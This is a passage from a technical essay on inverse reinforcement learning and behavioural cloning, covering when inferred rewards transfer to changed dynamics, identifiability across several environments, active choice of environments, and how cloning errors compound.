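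In the model, an owner's reward is the return on the land multiplied by a coefficient, plus a switching cost that depends on how long the field has been out of crops. The data determine the coefficient because returns vary over time, but they don't determine the switching costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues use two models to determine these costs. One, following earlier work by Scott, assumes that choosing not to plant has no switching cost. The other uses farmland resale prices to measure V, the value of a field to its owner.

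Both models give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, meaning that a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would eventually increase cropland by 5% to 6%. The two estimates must be equal because this change affects only the part of the reward that the data determine.

The second prediction concerns a tax on fertiliser. A year without crops lets soil recover nutrients, so a field needs less fertiliser when the owner plants it again. Kalouptsidi and colleagues represent the tax as an increase in the cost of replanting a field, equal to 10% of the estimated benefit of this rest. The model with zero switching costs predicts a 32% increase in cropland, while the model with land prices predicts a 16% decrease.

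The sign differs because resting a field appears to help in one model and harm in the other. When the switching cost of not planting is zero, planting costs an average of $722 an acre after a year of crops and $2,584 after a year without them. Resting the field therefore appears harmful, so a charge proportional to its benefit becomes a subsidy. In the model that uses land prices, the average costs are $1,229 and $1,119, so resting the field helps slightly.

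The second set of figures is more plausible, and a statistical test rejects the assumption of zero switching costs. But the land-price model assumes that a field's sale price equals its value to the owner, and its confidence intervals are wide. The evidence against the first model is stronger than the evidence that a tax would reduce cropland by 16%.

### Planning with log π

A learner can predict the fall from 0.80 to 0.33 at the junction, which looks like a success for reward inference, without trying to find the demonstrator's reward. It can fit a cloned policy π, use λ log π as the reward, and give that reward to a soft-optimal planner along with the dynamics, the discount factor and the list of remaining actions. The first calculation at the junction did this, because the feasible reward with V = 0 is log π.

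Planning with log π as the reward reproduces the cloned policy when only the dynamics change, but not when an action is removed, because the probabilities of the remaining actions then add up to less than 1. At x they add up to 0.1, so the value of x falls below zero and the planner avoids it.

In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) call log π, the log of the demonstrator's policy, a pseudo-reward. They prove that if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, log π correctly predicts its behaviour after any restriction of the available actions. More generally, log π is itself a feasible reward, so whenever all feasible rewards predict the same behaviour, log π predicts it too. In these situations, a more elaborate method of reward inference can improve on log π only by estimating the demonstrator's policy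 more accurately.

Rawat and Rust call log π a "trivial estimator" of the reward, but it still gives the right answer. The improvement over cloning therefore comes from the other information the planner uses. This includes the fact that turning left leads to x, and the assumptions that the demonstrator looks ahead with a known discount factor and takes better actions more often. The cloned policy contains none of this information.

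A defender of reward inference could fairly reply that it adds the assumption of purposeful choice to cloning, but this supports a weaker claim than Ng and Russell's, that the reward itself is the transferable description of a task. It also affects how to interpret experiments in which reward inference beats a cloned policy after an action is removed. The natural control is to run the same planner with log π as the reward. If this does equally well, the experiment shows the value of planning but is little evidence that the learner found the right reward.

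The assumptions can also make the planner worse than the clone. If the demonstrator doesn't find out that m is unavailable until reaching x, or is too short-sighted to care, the probability of turning left stays at 0.80, as the clone predicts. Rawat and Rust describe rational expectations as a strong assumption, because it means that people's beliefs about the dynamics match the actual dynamics. Recordings made while m was always available can't show how quickly the demonstrator would learn of its removal.

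### Values and welfare

Feasible rewards also give the same difference in value between two policies, because potential shaping cancels out of that difference. At the junction, always turning left and then taking m is worth about 1.9 more than always turning right under both rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference is the same for any two policies under the original dynamics and discount factor.

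This makes the loss in value, the measure Arora and Doshi recommend, usable in more cases. Under soft optimality, a researcher can calculate it in units of λ without knowing the true reward, as long as the environment's dynamics stay the same.

Every feasible reward also predicts the same behaviour if the demonstrator's choices become less noisy. At the junction, halving λ raises the probability of turning left from 0.80 to 0.96. A planner can do better than the person it learned from by removing the noise, provided the noise consists of mistakes. If it consists of passing preferences, as in the economists' version of the model, a planner that removes it ignores some of what the person wants.

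Predicting how people will behave after a change isn't enough to predict how it will affect their welfare. If every reward doubles, for example, we can predict the new behaviour, but the change helps someone whose rewards are mostly positive and hurts someone whose rewards are mostly negative. Demonstrations can't distinguish the two, because adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged.

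Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a further condition under which the change in welfare is determined. It holds, for instance, if the new behaviour is determined and the change does not affect the rewards and consequences of at least one action. Known additions to rewards always meet the condition. For a simulated firm outside the market when demand is low, the subsidy of 0.9 is worth 5.5 under all three models, while the 10% discount is worth 5.5, −0.3 or 89.8, depending on the model.

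### Estimating what the feasible rewards share

These results all assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. In practice it must estimate the policy and the dynamics, and small errors in these estimates can bias the final answer. Van der Laan and colleagues correct for this by calculating how the answer responds to small errors in each estimate and subtracting the resulting bias. Their method also gives confidence intervals and works with flexible machine-learning models of behaviour.

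They test it by estimating the value of a soft-optimal agent's behaviour in a simulated task with four actions. With 10,000 recorded trajectories, the correction reduces the average error from 0.064 to 0.009, and the nominal 95% confidence intervals contain the true value in 94% of trials. With 2,500 trajectories, coverage falls to 90%, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow in smaller samples.

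Van der Laan and colleagues then revisit two classic economic studies, removing one option in each. The first uses 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 American survey. On each day of an illness, an employed person decides whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The method predicts that people would make about 0.22 fewer visits per episode, with later visits discounted, if they couldn't see a doctor during the first three days. The estimate barely changes as the discount factor varies from 0.90 to 0.99. Donna Gilleskie's original 1998 study, which used a more restrictive model of preferences, also found a substantial reduction.

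The second application follows 2,104 couples who choose each year between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilisation. Removing sterilisation has almost no predicted effect on births, because most couples who would have chosen it switch to temporary contraception. A cloned policy that divided the probability of sterilisation between the other two options would also predict some switching, but it would not account for couples changing their choices in earlier years because they know that sterilisation will be unavailable later.

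In both applications, the estimated value of people's behaviour rises by about 0.4 in units of λ when they lose an option, but this doesn't mean that the restriction makes them better off. The measure leaves out the passing preferences that the model treats as noise, and once these are included, a soft-optimal person can't gain from losing an option. Neither survey observed people after the option had been removed, so the confidence intervals allow for sampling error but not for the possibility that people would respond differently from what the model predicts.

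## Changed dynamics: what one environment cannot settle and several can

Suppose the two roads at the junction swap destinations, so that L now leads to y and R leads to x. The demonstrator knows this, and nothing changes at x or y. The cloned policy still turns left with probability 0.8, as does a planner that uses the log π reward. Under the other reward worked out earlier, the demonstrator turned left only to reach x. Since R now leads there, a planner with that reward turns left with probability 0.2.

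Other feasible rewards give different answers. With the original roads, turning left is worth log 4, or 1.39, more than turning right under every feasible reward. The exchange lowers the value of turning left by 0.9Δ and raises the value of turning right by 0.9Δ, where Δ = V(x) − V(y), so the gap becomes log 4 − 1.8Δ.

| Δ | Why the demonstrator turned left before | Probability of L after the exchange |
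|---|---|---|
| −1.54 | Likes turning left, although x is worse than y | 0.98 |
| 0 | Likes turning left | 0.80 |
| 0.77 | Likes turning left and prefers x, in equal measure | 0.50 |
| 1.54 | Prefers x | 0.20 |
| 3.08 | Prefers x so much that it accepts a turn it dislikes | 0.02 |

A large enough Δ, positive or negative, brings the probability as close to 0 or 1 as we like. Every row fits the original demonstrations exactly. Cloning amounts to choosing the row with Δ = 0. If the engineer had recorded the action as "take the road to x" rather than "turn left", cloning would have amounted to choosing the row with Δ = 1.54.

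### No guarantee from one environment

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for rewards r(s,a,s') that may also depend on the next state. If the new dynamics P' differ from P after even one action in one state, demonstrations under P do not determine which policies are best under P'.

The reason is S'-redistribution, the shifting of reward between possible next states. Suppose that P' and P give different probabilities after action a in state s. Then for any number c there is a feasible reward with

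Σ P'(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s') = c,

where the sum runs over the next states s'. For example, raise the commuter's reward for a clear bridge by k and lower her reward for a jammed one by 4k. When the chance of a jam is 0.2, her average stays the same, because 0.8k − 0.2 × 4k = 0. When roadworks raise the chance to 0.6, her average falls by 2k. Since k can be any number, positive or negative, her average reward for taking the bridge during roadworks can be anything at all. The commuter who dislikes fast traffic is the case k = −8.

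Skalse and Abate measure how badly transfer can fail with a distance between rewards that depends on how differently the rewards rank policies. Two feasible rewards can be as far apart under P' as this distance allows, even if P' differs from P only slightly and only in one state, because a large enough k there outweighs every other reward in the task.

They illustrate the problem with a slippery grid. Someone who tries to move right ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to move right earns 1 on average under both rewards, so behaviour on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. On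 a dry grid, where every move goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

A new discount factor causes the same difficulty. Suppose the roads are in their original places but the demonstrator has γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9. The demonstrator would then turn left 80% of the time under the log π reward and 68% of the time under the reward for reaching x.

### Small changes in the dynamics

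These results put no limit on the size of the rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with such a limit, a reward inferred in one environment is guaranteed to transfer approximately to similar environments.

If roadworks raised the chance of a jam from 0.2 to only 0.21, the commuter who dislikes jams would take the bridge on 83% of mornings and the one who dislikes fast traffic on 84%. Adding k to the reward for fast traffic and subtracting 4k from the reward for a jam would now lower the bridge's average reward by 0.05k instead of 2k. For two rewards to lead to choices as different as before, they would have to differ by forty times as much, and a limit on the size of the rewards rules out such pairs.

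Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss in the new environment, up to a constant, by the larger of two terms. The first is how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal in the old environment under the inferred reward, which more data can reduce. The second is B² sin²θ, where B is the largest distance between any two rewards the learner considers possible, and θ is an angle that measures the change in the dynamics.

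This angle comes from the geometry of potential shaping. A reward on n states and k actions is a point in a space of nk dimensions. The shaping terms V(s) − γE_P[V(s')] form an n-dimensional subspace, and demonstrations don't determine where along it the true reward lies. The new dynamics have their own subspace, and θ is the largest principal angle between the two. If two rewards differ by B along the old subspace, at most B sin θ of that difference affects behaviour in the new environment.

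So a "small" change is one with a small θ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that sin θ is at most

γ/(1−γ) × √(n/k) × ‖P' − P‖,

where the last factor is the spectral norm, a measure of the overall change in the transition probabilities. With γ = 0.9, 100 states and five actions, the first two factors multiply to about 40. Since sin θ never exceeds 1, this bound is informative only if the overall change is below about 0.025.

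Large changes in the probabilities can also have a small θ. Suppose a wind makes the agent more likely to end up in some places and less likely to end up in others, by the same amounts from every state and after every action. The correction γ(E_P' − E_P)[V(s')] is then the same for every action, so behaviour doesn't change.

However, the guarantee is not an argument for inferring a reward. It covers every reward that is within the limit and makes the demonstrator nearly optimal. If the limit is loose enough, this includes the log π reward, which reproduces cloning, so the same bound applies to copying.

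### Watching the demonstrator under two dynamics

A second recording, made after the road crew exchanged the roads, would settle the question at the junction. The original recording gives

r(s,L) − r(s,R) + 0.9Δ = 1.39,

and the new one gives

r(s,L) − r(s,R) − 0.9Δ = the new log odds of turning left.

If the demonstrator now turns left 20% of the time, the new log odds are −1.39. Solving the two equations gives Δ = 1.54 and no preference for the left turn itself. If the demonstrator still turns left 80% of the time, Δ is zero and the preference is entirely for the turn itself.

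Cao and colleagues proposed this remedy for the general case and stated a condition under which it works, but their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can check directly. The formula with V holds in both environments, each with its own policy and its own V, and the reward is the same in both. Therefore

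λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γE_P₁[V₁(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γE_P₂[V₂(s')].

The learner knows the policies and the dynamics, so this is a set of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values V₁ and V₂. The equations can never determine the constant that can be added to every reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to this constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent.

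In all 100 trials with randomly generated dynamics, on tasks with 18 states and five actions, the rank was 35, the full 2 × 18 − 1. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares, where a random step replaced the demonstrator's chosen move 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

A second environment can also expose false assumptions. In a single environment, any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so no such policy can contradict the assumption of soft optimality. With two environments, the random trials have 90 equations with a rank of 35, so a reward that fits both policies exists only if the policies satisfy 55 further conditions. The policies of two demonstrators with different tastes will generally violate some of these conditions. This check matters because the remedy assumes that the reward is the same in both environments.

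The demonstrators can also differ in patience instead of surroundings. Suppose a second demonstrator at the original junction has γ = 0.5. If it turns left 68% of the time, the reward is for x, and if it turns left 80% of the time, the reward is for the turn itself. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this case too, and it is the same condition under which a state-only reward can be identified from a single demonstrator.

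### When an incomplete reward is enough

The two recordings at the junction determine Δ, but not how good x and y are compared with ending the trip at once. That comparison matters if L becomes a dead end that finishes the trip, because the prediction then depends on V(x) itself, but not if the new roads still lead to x and y, even if each road leads to one or the other at random.

Rolland and colleagues derive a second test from this. Demonstrations from two environments are enough for a third if watching the demonstrator in the third would add no information about the reward. Otherwise, at least one reward that fits both sets of demonstrations leads to a worse policy in the third. The test compares the ranks of matrices built from the dynamics and discount factors, so an experimenter can run it before collecting demonstrations.

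This second test is often the useful one when some variables, such as the weather, are outside anyone's control. Suppose a driver gets extra reward on sunny days. The chance of sun is the same whatever policy she follows, so this reward never affects her behaviour, and Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can reveal it. Not knowing this reward is harmless as long as she cannot control the weather.

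In one experiment, a state consisted of a position on a grid and a wind direction, and the wind pushed the demonstrator one step. The learner never fully identified the reward, but once it had watched four demonstrators under different wind patterns, further demonstrators added nothing, and the inferred reward produced the best policy under a new pattern.

Another experiment uses a standard model of a firm that invests in capital while its productivity varies at random. Observing the firm at two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, but full identification requires 799. The inferred reward still transferred to a third environment, where volatility was 15 times the higher of those two levels.

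### The right condition and the wrong reward

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where a learner with slightly imperfect knowledge can infer the true reward with its sign reversed.

The example has two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. The demonstrator gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the demonstrator does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

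Any β above zero gives a rank of 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, so the rank condition holds. But with β = 0.01, the actions have almost no effect in either environment, so the demonstrator chooses almost at random. It takes action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.498, and would do so with probability 0.502 if its reward had the opposite sign. Every other choice is an even split under both rewards. A learner would need about 200,000 recorded choices in state 0 to get the sign right 98% of the time. With far fewer, it may well infer the reversed reward, under which both demonstrators look nearly optimal.

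The error changes behaviour once actions affect which state comes next. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a third environment in which state 0 always leads to state 1. In state 1, action 1 keeps the agent there and action 0 returns it to state 0. A soft-optimal demonstrator in state 1 with the true reward stays there 66% of the time, while a planner with the reversed reward stays 36% of the time.

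To infer the reward, the learner needs variation in what the actions do. One training environment mostly leads to state 0 and the other mostly to state 1, but this difference doesn't help the learner because it doesn't depend on the action.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are in this respect. Demonstrations in one environment narrow the true reward down to a copy of that environment's shaping subspace. With perfect data from two environments, the reward lies where the two copies meet. With limited data, each copy thickens into a slab, and the reward lies in the overlap. The overlap is small if the slabs cross at right angles, but if they are almost parallel, it is a long sliver that can contain both the true reward and its opposite.

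Principal angles describe this for subspaces of any dimension. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to those that gave the earlier angles. The first principal angle between two environments' shaping subspaces is always zero, because constant rewards belong to every shaping subspace. The rank condition requires only that the second angle, θ₂, be above zero, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee depends on its size.

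If the inferred reward is within a distance e of the true one in each training environment, apart from shaping, then it is within e/sin(θ₂/2) of the true reward, apart from a constant. This bound is 1.4e when θ₂ is 90 degrees, 11e when it is 10 degrees, and 115e when it is 1 degree. The bound on the loss in a new environment grows with the square of the error in the reward. In the two-state example, θ₂ shrinks in proportion to β when β is small.

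The guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, but its constants are very large. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards no larger than 1, it multiplies the demonstrators' apparent shortfall from optimality by more than 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and reflect the worst case. The theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

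Their experiment supports the comparison. Two demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. The learner saw between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the inferred reward in a south wind, and also in still air with the action directions changed round, much like the exchange of roads at the junction. Stronger winds gave a larger θ₂, a more accurate reward and better transfer in both tests.

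### Choosing which environments to use

An experimenter who controls the environment can choose changes that reveal more about the reward. Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh studied this in 2017 as repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches a demonstrator pursue the same reward in a series of tasks. They showed that a learner who chooses the tasks can identify the reward if it sees the demonstrator's whole policy in each one. They also bounded the number of mistakes the learner makes when an adversary chooses the tasks.

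Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that sees only sample demonstrations, which are hard to collect. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the mass or friction of the objects on a table, but every demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. The learner has a fixed list of possible dynamics. In each round it picks one, watches one or more demonstrations and updates its inferred reward. It aims to minimise the worst loss in value across the list.

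The choice of dynamics depends on how strongly a soft-optimal policy would respond to a change in the reward under each. If a change would alter behaviour a lot, demonstrations under those dynamics are informative about it. If the change is potential shaping, or affects only unreachable states, behaviour stays the same and the demonstrations contain no information about it. Formally, this response is the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the reward's parameters.

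The learner adds up the information it already has about each aspect of the reward, and picks the dynamics that would add the most relative to those totals. Suppose it has 100 units about one aspect and one unit about another. Ten more units about the first would be a 10% increase, while half a unit about the second would be a 50% increase, so it picks the dynamics that would provide the half unit.

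The same ratio appears in a bound on the loss from planning with the current reward. The environment where the learner has most to learn is therefore also the one where its current reward has the worst guarantee. The ratio depends on the true reward, so the learner first needs a rough estimate, which it gets by cycling through the whole list in a warm-up phase.

Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the worst loss across the list. After the warm-up, the bound falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the list can reveal, but not on the length of the list. By contrast, a learner that cycled through 100 environments, only one of them informative, would spend 99 of every 100 rounds on uninformative ones.

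For dynamics outside the list, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that matter under the new dynamics but can't be learned from any environment on the list. More demonstrations do not reduce this term. The dead end is an example if the list contains only the junction with its original roads and with the roads exchanged.

These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known noise level. If the demonstrator departs from this model, the bounds have an extra term proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimality.

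### Results on unseen dynamics

The main experiment uses random tasks with 20 states, five actions and a list of ten dynamics. Each method sees 100 demonstrations from a simulated soft-optimal demonstrator. Villin and colleagues then measure its worst loss in value across 1,000 dynamics that were not on the list. They compare their method, with and without the warm-up, against these alternatives:

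- Environment design, an earlier method that looks for environments where the current reward is likely to do badly.
- Cycling through the list, and ordinary reward inference from a single environment.
- GAIL, which trains a scoring function to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from an imitator's. Here it also learns from a single environment.
- Behavioural cloning from a single environment.
- RIME, which imitates demonstrators across varied dynamics with a single policy.

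The table gives the loss multiplied by 100. "Uniform" means that all the dynamics on the list differ from one another by about the same amount, and "mixed" means that some are similar and others very different.

| Method | Environments in training | Uniform list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
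| Environment design | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward inference, cycling | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inference | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With one training environment, copying beat inferring a reward on both lists. This reverses the usual claim, but it fits the earlier point that planning with a wrong V can do worse than copying.

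With several environments, reward inference did much better, and on the uniform list even cycling through them was almost as good as active choice. But variety also helped imitation on that list. RIME's loss was about a third of the clone's, and it achieved most of the improvement without using a reward in new environments. On the mixed list, RIME did worse than the clone. Choosing environments carefully mattered much more there, and cycling through ten was barely better than cloning from one.

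Villin and colleagues also tested a set of dynamics under which rewards transfer perfectly, and all the methods performed similarly there. This is expected because such dynamics share a shaping subspace, so the demonstrator behaves the same way under all of them. The differences between environments that make copying fail also let a learner identify the reward.

In a second experiment, the demonstrator walks through mazes from a list of 100, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100. Active choice often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. A person might instead explore, or give up and stand still, so this inference relies heavily on the behaviour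 model.

### A clone that knows the dynamics

Neither imitation policy in the table takes the current dynamics into account. The clone has seen only one environment, and RIME has to use the same policy everywhere. At the junction, a demonstrator who wants to reach x turns left 80% of the time with the original roads and 20% of the time after the exchange. A single policy trained on equal numbers of both recordings turns left half the time in both cases, however much data it has. But the planner receives the new dynamics each time. Part of its advantage comes from this information, and a clone that took the dynamics as an input could share that part.

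At the junction, such a clone can do as well as the planner. Suppose L leads to x with probability q and otherwise to y, while R does the opposite. The log odds of turning left are

r(s,L) − r(s,R) + 0.9(2q − 1)Δ,

which is a straight line in q. If we fit a logistic regression to the recordings at q = 1 and q = 0, it makes the same prediction as the planner at every value in between, such as 50% at q = 0.5. It doesn't need a reward or a discount factor to do this.

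In a larger task, the answer depends on which environments the clone has to act in. It could learn a separate policy for each training environment, and with enough demonstrations it would match the demonstrator there. In those environments, the advantage of inferring a reward is that it needs less data. In the random tasks, ten separate policies contain at least 800 independent numbers, while the single reward behind them contains 100. With only 100 demonstrations in total, that gap could make a large difference.

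To handle unseen dynamics, the clone has to learn how behaviour varies with the dynamics. Describing the dynamics of one random task takes 1,900 numbers, and ten examples are far too few to learn the effect of each. The planner calculates these effects instead, so it should do clearly better. Its advantage would be smaller if the environments differed in only one or two known quantities, such as friction or wind strength. Economists face this simpler case when they include a frequently changed tax as an input to a reduced-form model.

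Villin and colleagues do not include such a clone among their baselines. They do suggest policies that take the dynamics as an input, but as a way to reduce the computation reward inference needs, since their method computes a separate optimal policy for every environment it uses.

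## States the demonstrator never visited

Even if the dynamics stay the same, a learner can reach states that are missing from the demonstrations. A skilled driver never drifts onto the verge, so she never shows how to get back from it, and cloning has no data there. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) argues that reward inference gets round this problem because a learner that has the reward can use it to train an agent to act in any state. During that training the agent also learns where its actions lead, so the advantage over cloning may come from the reward, the dynamics or both.

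### How a clone's errors compound

Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits. If each mistake affected only its own step, the clone would make about Tε mistakes in a task of T steps. With covariate shift, however, one mistake can lead to more, and these may continue until the task ends. Each of the T steps has at most an ε chance of starting such a run of mistakes, and a run lasts at most T steps, so the total can reach T²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived this quadratic bound for cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

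Walking a tightrope is close to this worst case. If a clone falls with probability 0.001 at each step and can't climb back, it loses an average of 0.055 steps of a ten-step walk and 4.9 steps of a hundred-step walk, which is about 90 times the loss for a walk ten times as long.

On a wide pavement, where the clone could correct a stumble within a step or two, the loss would grow only in proportion to the length of the walk, T. The bounds that Gokul Swamy and colleagues published in 2021, tabulated in notes by anruigu (2026), account for how easily the learner can recover. The bound for cloning is proportional to εT². If the demonstrator corrects the learner in the states it reaches, as in DAgger, the bound is proportional to εuT, where u measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. On the tightrope u is as large as T, so the corrections don't improve the bound.

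### When cloning avoids the quadratic loss

The quadratic bound treats ε as fixed, although longer demonstrations also contain more training examples. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that this assumption makes the usual view of cloning too pessimistic. The argument is simplest for a demonstrator that never randomises and a clone that matches every recorded action.

The clone follows the path the demonstrator would have taken until it first chooses a different action. Let q be the probability that this happens during an episode. When it does, the clone loses at most R, the largest total reward available; otherwise it loses nothing. Its expected loss is therefore at most Rq.

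The next step is to bound q. A wrong policy fits all N recorded episodes by luck with probability (1 − q)^N. If the learner chooses from M candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate that fits the records has q below log(M/δ)/N. This gives

loss ≤ R × log(M/δ)/N.

With a million candidates, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.7% of R. The length of the task affects the bound only through R and M. If the reward is 1 for finishing and nothing otherwise, R is 1 for a task of any length. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. Foster, Block and Misra prove a similar result for cloning with the standard logarithmic loss. They also cover demonstrators that randomise, though part of the error then falls only as 1/√N.

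The loss becomes quadratic again if the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step, because the learner then has T separate rules to learn and log M also grows in proportion to T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves a matching lower bound. For a task with |S| states and T steps, a learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't guarantee a loss below the order of |S|T²/N, even if it can ask the demonstrator what to do in the states it visits.

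Continuous actions add a separate difficulty, because a clone never reproduces a steering angle exactly. It therefore disagrees with the demonstrator at every step, and the counting argument gives no useful bound. The result then depends on whether the system amplifies small errors. If deviations grow by 10% a step, a one-millimetre error becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

So cloning doesn't always compound its errors, and long tasks don't necessarily favour reward inference. But these guarantees only cover a clone that starts where the demonstrator starts. They don't apply if something external, such as a gust of wind or a person moving the robot, puts the clone in an unfamiliar state.

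### What avoidance reveals

A world with two states, p (the path) and o (off the path), can illustrate what a learner can infer about an unfamiliar state. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other. The demonstrator always stays in p, so the learner has no record of what the demonstrator would do in o.

If the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrations settle what to do in o. Staying in p is strictly optimal only if p has a higher reward than o, since otherwise the demonstrator could move to o, remain there and do at least as well. And if p has the higher reward, an agent in o should return. Every state-only reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour strictly optimal therefore gives the right answer in a state the demonstrator never visited. (With more than two states, such rewards can disagree about which way to go.)

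If the reward may also depend on the action, the demonstrator's behaviour in p does not determine the best action in o. Suppose γ = 0.9, either action in p earns 1, staying in o earns 0.5, and moving out of o earns −5. The path might be a road and o a ditch that is hard to climb out of. Staying in p forever is worth 10, while moving to o is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the demonstrator is right to stay. From o, however, staying is worth 5 and returning is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, so the best action is to stay in o.

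The demonstrator avoids o, which shows that even its best option there is not good enough to justify the move, but it doesn't show which option is best. If both actions in p earn 1, then any rewards below 1 for the two actions in o fit the demonstrations. With 0.5 for staying in o, the learner should move back to p if that move earns more than −4 and stay if it earns less.

A demonstrator that sometimes slipped into state o would provide the missing evidence. Soft-optimal demonstrators do slip, but a more skilled one can be less informative about recovery because it may slip so rarely that the learner never records it.

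### Steering back without knowing the reward

Suppose a planner has the dynamics and a reward of 1 for staying in p, the only recorded behaviour, and 0 for everything else. From o it returns to p, because it can earn 1 per step there. This reward contains no information about what is wrong with o or why the demonstrator likes p. It only copies the policy, as using log π as the reward would, but planning with it still selects an action in o, where the clone has no data.

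Whether returning is correct still depends on the true reward. The table gives the value of three policies, starting in o.

| True reward | Stay in o | Return to p | Choose at random in o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in p and 0.5 in o, whatever the action | 5.0 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| The same, but moving out of o earns −5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The last column shows the crudest clone, which acts at random in o. Under the first reward, knowing the dynamics is enough to do better than this clone. Under the second, the planner does slightly worse than the clone because it returns to p when it should have stayed in o. A learner can't tell which row applies without knowing the true reward.

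Several methods use this kind of artificial reward deliberately. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learner can use ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward to imitate a demonstrator that doesn't randomise, and it bounds how far their behaviour can differ. *Random Expert Distillation* calculates a fixed reward from an estimate of which states and actions the demonstrator's behaviour covers, and like the first method, it doesn't need to find out what the demonstrator wants.

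Other methods match how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action there. The best known is GAIL, which appeared earlier among the baselines for changed dynamics. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) presents it as a way to learn a policy directly, as if the learner had first inferred a reward and then optimised it. The learner practises in the environment and changes its policy so that it is harder to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's using a scoring function. Arenz and Neumann, in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, describe this as matching the distribution produced by the learner's policy to the demonstrator's.

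In the two-state world, suppose imperfect training makes the learner leave p on 1% of steps. If it always returns immediately, it spends about 1% of its time in o. If it chooses at random in o, it spends about 2% there, and if it never returns, it eventually spends all its time there. The demonstrator spends no time in o, so always returning immediately matches its behaviour most closely. The learner discovers through practice that moving leads back to p, although no demonstration contains that move.

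Cloning compares actions only in the states that the demonstrator visited, so it doesn't account for this difference. Matching visits does, and its bound in the table anruigu gives grows only in proportion to εT. This ε measures the mismatch between the learner's and the demonstrator's runs, which is harder to reduce than a clone's error on individual actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that a learner that knows the dynamics can reduce the loss from the order of |S|H²/N to |S|H^1.5/N when the demonstrator doesn't randomise. For a 100-step task, this is a tenfold improvement, up to constants, and it doesn't require inferring a reward.

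Matching doesn't reveal the reward, however. Once the learner's visits are the same as the demonstrator's, even the best scoring function can't distinguish the two, so it gives every visited state and action the same score. Before that point, the scores depend on the learner's current mistakes as well as on the demonstrator. Suppose the path closes and the learner has to choose between a dangerous place and one that is merely out of the way. The demonstrator never visited either, so matching can't separate them. This is consistent with Villin and colleagues' experiment on new dynamics, in which GAIL, trained in a single environment, did worse than cloning.

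### When estimating a reward paid off

The most direct comparison is by Bilal Piot, Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin, who asked in 2013 whether it is worth estimating a reward at all. In their theoretical analysis, Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, bound a clone's loss by

2‖R‖ε/(1 − γ)²,

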